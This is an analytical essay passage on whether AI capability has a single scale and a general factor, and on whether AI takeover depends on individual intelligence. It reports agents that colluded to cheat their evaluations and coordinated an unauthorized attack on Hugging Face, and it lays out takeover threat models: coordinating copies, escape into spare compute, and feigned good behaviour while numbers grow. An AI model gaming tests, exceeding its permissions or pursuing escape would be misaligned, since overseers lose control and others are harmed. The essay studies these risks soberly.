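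Schneider thinks AI may never go through a stage of strict AGI, her term for AI that matches a normal human across the board. Language models already surpass us in some ways, and developers would have to "dumb down" those abilities to produce a machine with an ordinary human profile. She therefore questions what she calls the Standard View, that AI will reach strict AGI first and become superintelligent soon afterwards. People who wait for strict AGI as the sign that superintelligence is near could miss its approach.

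This warning holds even if intelligence has a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that everyone who reaches the summit of a mountain has passed the three-quarter mark, though not necessarily by the same path. They also deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, but the warning doesn't depend on that claim.

They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. The weighting argument does not support this prediction, and the difference in architecture supports it only weakly. That difference is a good reason to expect AI to have different strengths from ours, but a calculator works nothing like a brain and still beats us at every kind of arithmetic it does. Schneider is more cautious, and thinks that AI may never outpace us in every respect and that some future combination of language models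 with older, rule-based methods may become superintelligent.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued earlier that an impressive result is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would have let them learn many other things. We can therefore reasonably infer that they are intelligent. We can't infer the same about a chess program from its play alone, because it may have got its skill in some other way.

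Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says that developers can increase a machine's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table for a video game, which stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could reach any level of skill at that game, but it would be no use in a different game.

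Real systems have shown a similar weakness. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes to a system's score in proportion to

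difficulty of generalization / (prior knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty of generalization is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Two systems can be equally good at Dota 2, and the one that needed a thousand hours of practice will score far higher than the one that needed 45,000 years. In people, a test of skill is also a rough test of learning ability, because human lifetimes limit how much practice anyone can get. No such limit applies to machines.

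He makes a similar point about g with an analogy to physical fitness. If we tested a group of people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and running a marathon, the results would all correlate, and we could extract a general factor of physical fitness. But even the fittest person would be helpless on the surface of Venus. We can extend the analogy by entering a forklift in the contest. It could lift more than any of the people but couldn't swim, and its average score across the events would be almost useless for predicting what it can do.

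Chollet still wants to compare AI with humans. He says the field needs a definition of intelligence that allows comparisons between any two systems, and he built a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which relies only on knowledge close to what humans have innately. His measure applies to a chosen scope of tasks, so those tasks still have to be weighted. He argues for openly choosing human tasks, because human intelligence is itself specialized and we have no universal standard to use instead. His objection that developers can produce skill through extensive training also applies to ARC, since developers who know what the puzzles are like can train a model on large numbers of similar ones.

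### "There is no IQ for AI"

Some writers on AI safety say that there is no IQ for AI, and that the vague idea of one does practical harm. Charts of AI takeoff often have a vertical axis for "capability" with no units. The people who draw them don't quite mean the size of the largest model, its effect on the economy or its skill at deceiving people. Nobody had defined levels of capability in 2023 either, so no test could settle a disagreement among three pioneers of modern AI that year. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were warning about superhuman systems, while Yann LeCun said that AI was nowhere near the level of a cat or a dog.

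These writers also think the idea makes people complacent, because those who expect AI to climb through recognizable levels may also expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens governments into acting before AI can do anything worse. They say AI abilities haven't arrived in the order a single scale would predict. Computers mastered chess and logic first, though people once considered these the height of human thought. By 2023 language models could write fluent essays and still miscount the letters in a word. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and outside tools also change what a model can do, so it isn't clear what an IQ score would apply to.

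Critics of this position reply that abilities rising together are a sign of a general factor. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, models improved at many tasks at once, including some that surprised their developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score and finds that it predicts the model's results on different benchmarks well, although one model can rank above another in coding and below it in understanding images. A general factor also doesn't have to predict which ability will come next, just as a child's IQ doesn't predict whether she will learn chess before the violin.

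Rejecting the idea of an AI IQ seems to give people more reason to expect warning shots. If dangerous abilities develop separately, one of them is more likely to appear alone, in time for people to notice. If they rise together, a system that can cause a limited disaster may already be close to causing an unlimited one, and there may be no warning. People who reject the idea can still say that nobody knows which ability the warning will come from, or whether anyone will be testing for it.

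A narrower warning from psychology is that we shouldn't imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. That score would be 53 standard deviations above the mean, which on a normal curve corresponds to about one person in 10⁶²⁰. Imagining a superintelligence this way confuses g, which describes how people differ from one another, with the ability to achieve any goal in any domain from any kind of information. It can also lead us to expect a human profile, such as that of a brilliant professor who solves every equation but is naive about office politics. A real system might not be strong or weak where we expect. Bostrom makes much the same point in his remark about an IQ of 6,455, so people on both sides of the argument about a single scale can accept it.

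### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend that AI evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. They show that a model with a higher ARC score doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. They trace the interest in intelligence to three assumptions: that we want systems that can do many things (generality), that some fixed set of tasks reveals intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property inside the system (realism).

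Dhar and colleagues propose keeping only generality. In their example, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot on handball and badminton alone, and it fails at polo. Another looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and finds nothing that fits their conflicting demands. A third aims for good performance across all three and succeeds. The example illustrates the proposal more than it tests it, since Dhar and colleagues decided how each robot would do.

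Their formal definition of a model's generality is

E_G(M) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. Generality is the average score on tasks drawn from Q. But the probabilities in Q are weights, as in a weighted sum, so a different Q can rank the models differently. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would want to know what the sample should represent. Under the proposal, evaluators do at least have to state which Q they chose.

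An average score also hides which tasks a model succeeds at. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, they plot each model's success against task difficulty, calculate the spread S of the curve, and use 1/S as a direct measure of generality. A model scores highly if its successes fall within a narrow band of difficulty.

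The formula can give a less capable model a higher score. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The formula gives the first 3.5 and the second 0.43, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. The measure may be useful alongside a separate measure of the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve, but it can't replace one.

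A profile avoids the weighting problem because it doesn't combine capabilities into one score. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a separate scale for each capability, with each level tied to the proportion of people who can answer questions of that difficulty. Software engineering already has a similar scale, which measures a task by the number of hours a human engineer would need to complete it. Such profiles still compare AI with humans but let each user decide which capabilities matter, so they fit the weighting argument better than a single measure of generality does.

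### What the view concedes and still denies

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence comes in degrees and that AI may become extremely capable. They object that a single scale loses a huge amount of information, but only "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". If AI abilities correlate strongly, a single score will be useful for prediction, though someone must still choose what goes into it.

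People who hold this view still deny that a result on one kind of task is evidence of a system's overall abilities. On their view, sceptics can't use a bizarre mistake to show that a model lacks general intelligence, and enthusiasts can't use an IQ test to show that it has the abilities of a bright human. Taken strictly, this claim is too strong. If abilities correlate across existing models, a new model's result on one task is some evidence about its other abilities, at least if it is built in much the same way. If it is built very differently, the result may be almost worthless as evidence.

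On this view, there is also no particular moment when AI as a whole will reach human level. Forecasters would have to specify which abilities they mean and how good those abilities must be. The view is still compatible with an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument used only one ability, designing machines. A system that was superb at AI research and poor at nearly everything else could start one, provided the research didn't depend on the things it was poor at.

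## The view that takeover risk does not depend on any one system's intelligence

Both of the views so far compare one AI system with one person. Two groups of writers think, for different reasons, that we can learn little from this comparison about the risk of takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The first group argues that systems no cleverer than people could take over if there were enough of them. The second argues that even a much cleverer system would probably lack the power to take over, because power depends mostly on things outside the system.

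### How many workers a computing budget can run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the first group's case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems are already working together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could succeed. He thinks AI that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer would be dangerous enough, even without superintelligence. He does not dispute the usual story, in which a superintelligence invents new weapons and manipulates everyone.

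His reason is that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and a copy needs 10¹⁴ per second to work at about human speed. With the computation used for training, the developer could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds (317 million years), or 317 million copies for one year.

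The copies don't sleep, so together they would work 317 million × 24 = 7.6 billion hours a day. Matching that would take 950 million people working eight hours a day, and the world has about 5 billion people of working age. If the training run lasted three months, the same machines could run about four times as many copies at once.

The result depends heavily on the two inputs:

| Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year | Work-hours a day | Equivalent eight-hour workers |
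|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 7.6 billion | 950 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 760 million | 95 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 | 760,000 | 95,000 |

The first row has Karnofsky's figures. The second uses Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run the system, and the third also assumes that training takes a thousandth of the computation. Karnofsky notes that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived later, after a bigger training run. By the same logic, the less computation human-level AI takes to train, the fewer copies its developer can run when training finishes. The workforce in the third row is smaller than Google's, and people don't expect Google's staff to take over the world.

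Karnofsky answers that the first day's number is only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. This is plausible, but in the third row it means nearly all of the danger comes from growth after the first day, and that growth depends on how fast people can build chips and power stations.

### What an IQ score leaves out

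One of these copies would get the same score on an IQ test whether it was the only copy or one of 317 million. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes two forms of superintelligence whose advantages such a score does not measure. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization. The third form, quality superintelligence, is a mind that is vastly cleverer than ours but not necessarily faster. It is the only form that an IQ comparison is meant to describe.

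Number and speed help in different ways. Suppose a project needs T years of one person's thinking, and a fraction s of that thinking has to happen in order, because each step depends on the one before. The project also involves W years of waiting for the outside world, for concrete to set or a regulator to reply. With N workers who think k times as fast as a person, the project takes at least

T(s + (1 − s)/N)/k + W

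If T = 10 years, s = 10% and W = 1 year, one person needs 11 years. A million people need 2 years, because they can't divide up the year of thinking that has to happen in order. A million workers who think 100 times as fast as people need one year and about four days. Someone with a fixed computing budget may also be able to trade copies for speed, for example by running 3.17 million copies at 100 times human speed instead of 317 million at human speed.

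Shared knowledge is another advantage. Training a surgeon takes about ten years, and training a second takes another ten. Once developers train an AI system to do a job, every copy can do it from the start, and they can update all the copies at once when they improve the system.

The copies also share their weaknesses. If a thousand doctors examine the same patient, some will probably catch a mistake that the others make, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake or be fooled by the same trick. Adding copies therefore increases the amount of work done much more than it increases the reliability of the judgements behind it.

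Karnofsky's argument depends more on coordination than on any other advantage, but coordination is the one he explains least. He remarks in a footnote that AI systems could e-mail each other. People can do that too, and most conspiracies fail because their members want different things or don't trust one another, not because they can't communicate. Copies of one model might have less trouble with this than people do, since they start with the same training, but they wouldn't necessarily all pursue a common plan.

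### Conquest by small groups

Small groups have also taken over much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, collected three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He used them to argue against a simple model in which a would-be conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined.

For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies from neighbouring native peoples, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their own side. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their native allies and ruled them as well. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque captured several of the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean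 for Portugal.

Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' success to better technology and better strategy, which included playing local powers off against each other. This explanation doesn't require the conquerors to have been born smarter than the people they conquered. His cases don't support Karnofsky's headcount argument, since the conquerors were few, but they do support the more general claim that comparing individual intelligence is a poor way to predict who wins.

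The main objection is that much of the conquistadors' success was due to smallpox, which killed a large part of the Aztec population and wrecked the army's chain of command. Defenders of the essay reply that disease gave Europeans no such help in Asia, where Afonso succeeded anyway. But Afonso captured ports rather than whole civilizations, so his case, which best withstands the objection, is also the least like a takeover. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read more of the history and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

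He also chose three successes, so the precedents show that a small group can conquer a divided society, but not how often it happens. Pánfilo de Narváez had similar technology and the backing of the same king when he marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four people survived.

### Why ability might not turn into power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the second group's case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as profoundly as electricity did. They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability (how well a system performs tasks) with power (its ability to change its environment). In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish considers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's diagrams central to the disagreement. It shows more capability leading to more power, and more power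 leading to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that more capability will bring more power, and try to keep that power from leading to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can also keep more capability from bringing more power.

In a later guide to the essay, they describe four stages between an advance in AI and its effects. Developers build a model, someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use it, and then organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

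This is a claim about W in the formula above. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that waiting for the outside world takes up most of the time needed for anything that matters, and that an AI system can't shorten this wait by improving its own design. They therefore doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, though they add in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI systems do achieve self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks that outside factors limit what intelligence can do, but he expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time.

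Many researchers try to align AI systems, or give them goals that match ours. In a separate argument about safety, the essay Narayanan and Kapoor wrote reflects their view that people can control AI systems without aligning them, by limiting what the systems can do. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the essay, writes that a growing share of people's jobs would consist of working with AI and controlling it.

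They also argue that AI should be compared with trained teams using their own tools, not with human biology alone, because people owe most of their abilities to tools. On this basis they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform such teams at forecasting political events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to produce the best possible forecasters. They replied that they were never talking about unaided brains. This answers his objection but doesn't help much with takeover, because the best tools people have may soon be AI systems, and people would lose the use of those systems in a takeover.

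Critics think the essay infers too much from slow adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A largely sympathetic review published by O'Reilly complains that the essay only briefly discusses the risks of scale, meaning the volume and speed at which AI lets someone act. Karnofsky and Bostrom count both among AI's advantages.

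In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that slow adoption explains why AI won't transform the job market overnight, but doesn't protect against misuse, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse they rely on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They were writing about human attackers, but an AI system that attacked on its own wouldn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it either.

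### Two targets that a dangerous AI would have to hit

*The bullseye framework* (2023), a forum essay by a computational physicist, argues against AI doom with a picture of two targets. To take over, an AI system must want to, and it must also be able to. This gives four cases:

| | Does not seek takeover | Seeks takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot take over** | flawed tool | warning shot |
| **Can take over** | friendly superman | human extinction or enslavement |

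The author expects AI to stay in the top row for a very long time. Failed attempts would alert people and make later attempts harder. The two questions aren't independent, because a weak system may realize it would lose and so not try.

Most of the essay's case is about ability. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so we should expect AI to have some too. Developers will mostly remove the flaws that affect the job they built the system for. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not harm his chess, and an AI system's worst errors might similarly stay hidden until it tried something new, such as taking over the world. Some steps in any plan would also be impossible to calculate. No system, however intelligent, could reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats, because the log doesn't contain enough information. Developing new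 weapons would probably take long trial and error in laboratories, which would give people a chance to notice.

The essay also argues that AI systems with different goals would be rivals, and that a newer rival might overtake a system that waited for the perfect moment to rebel. Some would therefore rebel too early and put humanity on its guard. The essay also predicts that the best AI will be a team of specialists under a manager, just as a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner would beat the world's best triathlete in a relay race. If the manager misbehaved, people could replace it and keep the specialists.

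In the comments on the essay, one reader suggests that a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best in many fields, which no human is. Another replies that general-purpose AI tends to improve at most things at once. The triathlon example suggests a simpler reply, that a team can have every skill a takeover needs even if no single member does. One reply to *The bullseye framework* objects that it rebuts particular disaster scenarios without showing that humanity survives in the long run.

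### Where the two groups meet

The framework cites the world's eight billion people as examples of general intelligences that can't take over the world. This is true of each person individually, but people together run the planet, and chimpanzees have no say in it. Karnofsky's argument is about a population, which could be dangerous even if each member is harmless on its own.

The argument about rivals is a better reply to Karnofsky. He says that a balance of power between companies' AI systems won't protect us if the systems are willing to coordinate against us. The systems might not be willing, and then people could side with some of them against the others. But Cortés won because his opponents were divided. AI systems could exploit human rivalries in the same way, and it isn't obvious which side would be more divided.

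Some evidence on coordination comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research organization METR. (Cotra also wrote the report behind Karnofsky's figures.) About 1,200 agents colluded to cheat in their tests, and agents coordinated the several-day attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

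So a large group of agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it, and can do real damage even when each agent has worse judgement than a person. We would not have predicted this by comparing one agent with one researcher. The incident doesn't show how many agents the attack needed, since a few may have done all the essential work. It also counts against the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while they develop it, because these agents were still in testing.

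One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". In the bullseye framework, a warning shot requires a system that aims to take over, so this incident would count as a flawed tool. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how an automated test scored their answers. They could cooperate against a company's interests without aiming to take over, which suggests that the line between the framework's two columns matters less than it seems to.

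Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agents' power came from outside them. OpenAI supplied the computers and started every one of the 1,200 agents. The number of copies also depends on people, since someone has to buy the chips and pay for the electricity. The two groups are closer than they seem, because neither thinks that intelligence is enough by itself. They disagree about whether people will give AI systems the power and resources they would also need.

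Karnofsky expects AI systems to be widely deployed because it will be profitable. Companies would use them to make decisions and run robots, and armies might let them operate drones. The systems could behave well for years while their numbers grew, much as a discontented population mostly avoids uprisings until it sees a real chance of success. Dkalish adds that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will push companies to overcome the obstacles that slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that institutions too slow to modernize air traffic control would also be slow to give up control of everything else, and that people could set limits in the meantime. Their reply is a good reason to expect a delay, but in Karnofsky's scenario the AI systems' numbers grow during that delay.

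Karnofsky thinks strict limits on the number of copies would not remove the danger either, because they would leave most of the world's computing power available to any system that escaped, and one copy could make others. The researcher Carl Shulman describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Slow adoption would not protect against such a system, because it could spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. Protection would have to come from the kind of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and they say governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

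## Whether AI systems show a general factor, and what causes it

To take over, AI systems would need many abilities, such as hacking, planning and persuasion, so it matters whether a system that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. Researchers have studied this with the psychologists' method. They treat each AI model as a person and each benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) as a test, then look for a general factor in the correlations between scores.

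Studies that look for a general factor in AI systems nearly always find a large one. Interpreting it is harder, because AI models differ in ways that people don't. Some came out years after others, some are a thousand times larger than others, and the companies that build them choose which abilities to work on.

### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next word of a text; 31%) and reasoning (17%). They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

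Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one, however. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 typically for human tests, so the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. Among the factors, comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Human test batteries also contain broad abilities below g, so a psychologist could reasonably put a general factor above these three.

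The evidence for the three factors is also weak. Burnell and colleagues tested 29 models, which is very few for 27 tasks. Their statistics show that the factors fit the data poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks similarly. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, the next-highest model scored 1.04, and most scored below zero. The factor may mainly describe how those two models differed from the other 27.

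Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four broad abilities below the general factor, as in one theory of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

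The choice of tests probably makes this factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The three tests of specialized knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are practically one test counted three times. None of the tests covered spatial ability.

Measurement error explains less of the gap between the AI and human correlations. The AI tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while the subtests of a standard adult IQ test have a published average of 0.88. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises the human correlation from about 0.48 to 0.54 and the AI correlation from 0.73 to 0.75. Ilić and Gignac suspect that human tests are less reliable in practice, at 0.75 to 0.80, but that would raise the corrected human correlation to only about 0.61.

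They were reluctant to call their factor intelligence and suggested that it might be "artificial general achievement". Their reason is close to Chollet's. An intelligence test is supposed to present new problems, but language models train on huge amounts of text about the subjects in these tests. None of the 12 tests was a good measure of how a model handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) draws on the 39 benchmarks that the research group combines into a single capability index. It includes only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights.

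The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights to understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This component, nicknamed "Claudiness", is uncorrelated with general capability by construction, and GPT-5, a very capable model, was among the five lowest.

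Four studies used newer models or different tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) took benchmark scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same leaderboard, with four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in six domains, and *CogBattery* (2026) gave models cognitive tasks of the kind psychologists give to people.

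| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | at least 58% (calculated) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | up to 39 | | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | | 82% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | cognitive tasks | | 39% |
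| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |
| *People, typical battery* | | | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some studies used principal components and others used factor models, but in most of these studies the general factor is larger than human g. *CogBattery* is the exception, and found two dimensions rather than one. This may be because its tasks are noisier. But they are also less like the tests that companies advertise their results on, and that difference could matter a great deal for explaining the general factor.

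Zhu also tested how well one factor predicts scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. The professional benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own, but with the best-fitting statistical methods, three factors predicted their scores slightly better than one did. The squared error was 0.037 lower, on a scale where the scores have a variance of about 1. With another family of methods, the single factor predicted better. One number therefore captures most of what these benchmarks have in common, but probably not all of it.

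### Whether the general factor rose and fell

Krakauer argues that the general factor is already weakening. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores are missing, so his main analysis uses five benchmarks and the 19 models with scores on all of them. The five benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in these scores.

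To look for change, he split the models by release date and used four of the five benchmarks, leaving out science:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to the companies' shared approach in 2023, when all of them were training larger networks on more text. Models then differed mainly in scale. Later, some companies specialized in step-by-step reasoning, programming or tool use, and abilities became less correlated across models.

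The first and last rows provide almost no evidence, because a few points will usually lie fairly close to some line by chance. With four columns of random numbers, the first component would explain a little over 70% of the variance for three models and roughly 60% for four. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that four models are too few for a significance test. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 across four models, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.7 to almost 1.

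The remaining fall, between the two middle periods, is from 92% to 77% with the science benchmark included. This is the best evidence for a decline, but each period has only seven models. With so few, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96.

Krakauer also ran an analysis that adds the models one at a time in order of release. On four benchmarks, the first component always explains at least 90% of the variance, and its share falls only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. He argues that the early models stay in the sample and hide the later decline. This is reasonable, because a sample with both very old and very new models will show strong correlations whatever the new ones are like. The analysis therefore neither supports nor refutes a decline among recent models.

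### High ability and narrow samples

People show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac cite a 1989 study by the psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel, which reported that mental tests correlate most strongly among people with low IQs. Kovacs and Conway attribute this to the bottleneck of attention, and language models might have a similar bottleneck, such as the ability to follow instructions. A model that can't follow instructions will fail at law, arithmetic and programming alike, while one that follows them perfectly can still be better at some of these subjects than others.

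But a narrower range of ability in the sample would also weaken the correlations, even if abilities were organized the same way at every level. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a general part, with variance G across models, and a part specific to that benchmark, with variance 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at G/(G + 1). If G fell from 9 to 2.7, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.73, as it did between Krakauer's second and third periods.

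The standard deviation of the general part is 3 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second. So if overall ability varied a little over half as much among the models of 2024 as among those of 2023, the correlations would fall by this much even if the underlying relationship between the abilities had not changed.

The later models were probably less spread out. Krakauer's second period lasts 13 months and the third lasts six, and the second includes models as far apart as Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, so the best models had less room to differ.

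Researchers who study people can avoid this problem by comparing high-ability and low-ability groups with the same spread. A similar AI study could compare sets of older and newer models whose overall scores vary equally, using harder benchmarks for the newer set. If the correlations were still weaker in the newer set, that would be much stronger evidence that the general factor had weakened.

When Krakauer removes the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks become negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He takes this as another sign of specialization, with models gaining in one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation would give nearly the same average even if models made no such trade-offs. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must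 add up to about zero. When five quantities of similar variance always add up to zero, their average correlation is about −1/4.

Once the general factor is removed, competition mathematics scores still correlate with graduate science scores at +0.59, and programming scores with school arithmetic scores at +0.53. This suggests there may be two narrower clusters below the general factor.

"Rise and fall" is too strong a description. The general factor may have weakened a little between 2023 and 2024, but a narrower sample would explain the figures about as well. There is no sign of a collapse since then: in Zhu's data from July 2026, the first component accounts for 79% of the variance on 12 benchmarks. Zhu's sample includes weaker models too, so this doesn't settle what has happened among the very best ones.

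### How much release date explains

Later models tend to be better at everything, which can produce a general factor even among unrelated skills. Suppose the release dates of a set of models have a standard deviation of one year, and scores for translating Welsh and designing circuits both rise by 2 points a year. Among models released on the same day, each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Across the whole set, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.8, because both rise with release date.

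Release date then contributes a variance of 2² = 4 to each skill, and everything else contributes 1, so each skill has a total variance of 5. The covariance between the skills is 4, because the date is the only thing they share. The correlation is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, which is higher than the average in most of the studies above. If we subtract the time trend from both skills, the correlation drops to zero.

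Krakauer removed the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only the amount by which each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Yet removing the trend lowered the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component only from 90% to 77%.

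Comparing 0.82 with 0.71 slightly understates the fall, because 0.82 is the average correlation for a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks behind the 0.71, the first component explains 90% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before adjusting for date. A rough check gives a similar figure. If date accounts for around 60% of the variance in each benchmark and the rest correlates at 0.71, the total correlation should be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.88.

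So in these data, the straight-line trend alone would produce a correlation of about 0.6. Part of the remaining correlation could still be an effect of time, because Krakauer reports that progress sped up around the middle of 2024, and a straight line doesn't fully remove a trend that bends.

Zhu found a similar result in a larger sample. Release date accounted for half of the variance in the main factor. Removing the release-date trend reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%.

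### Model size and training data

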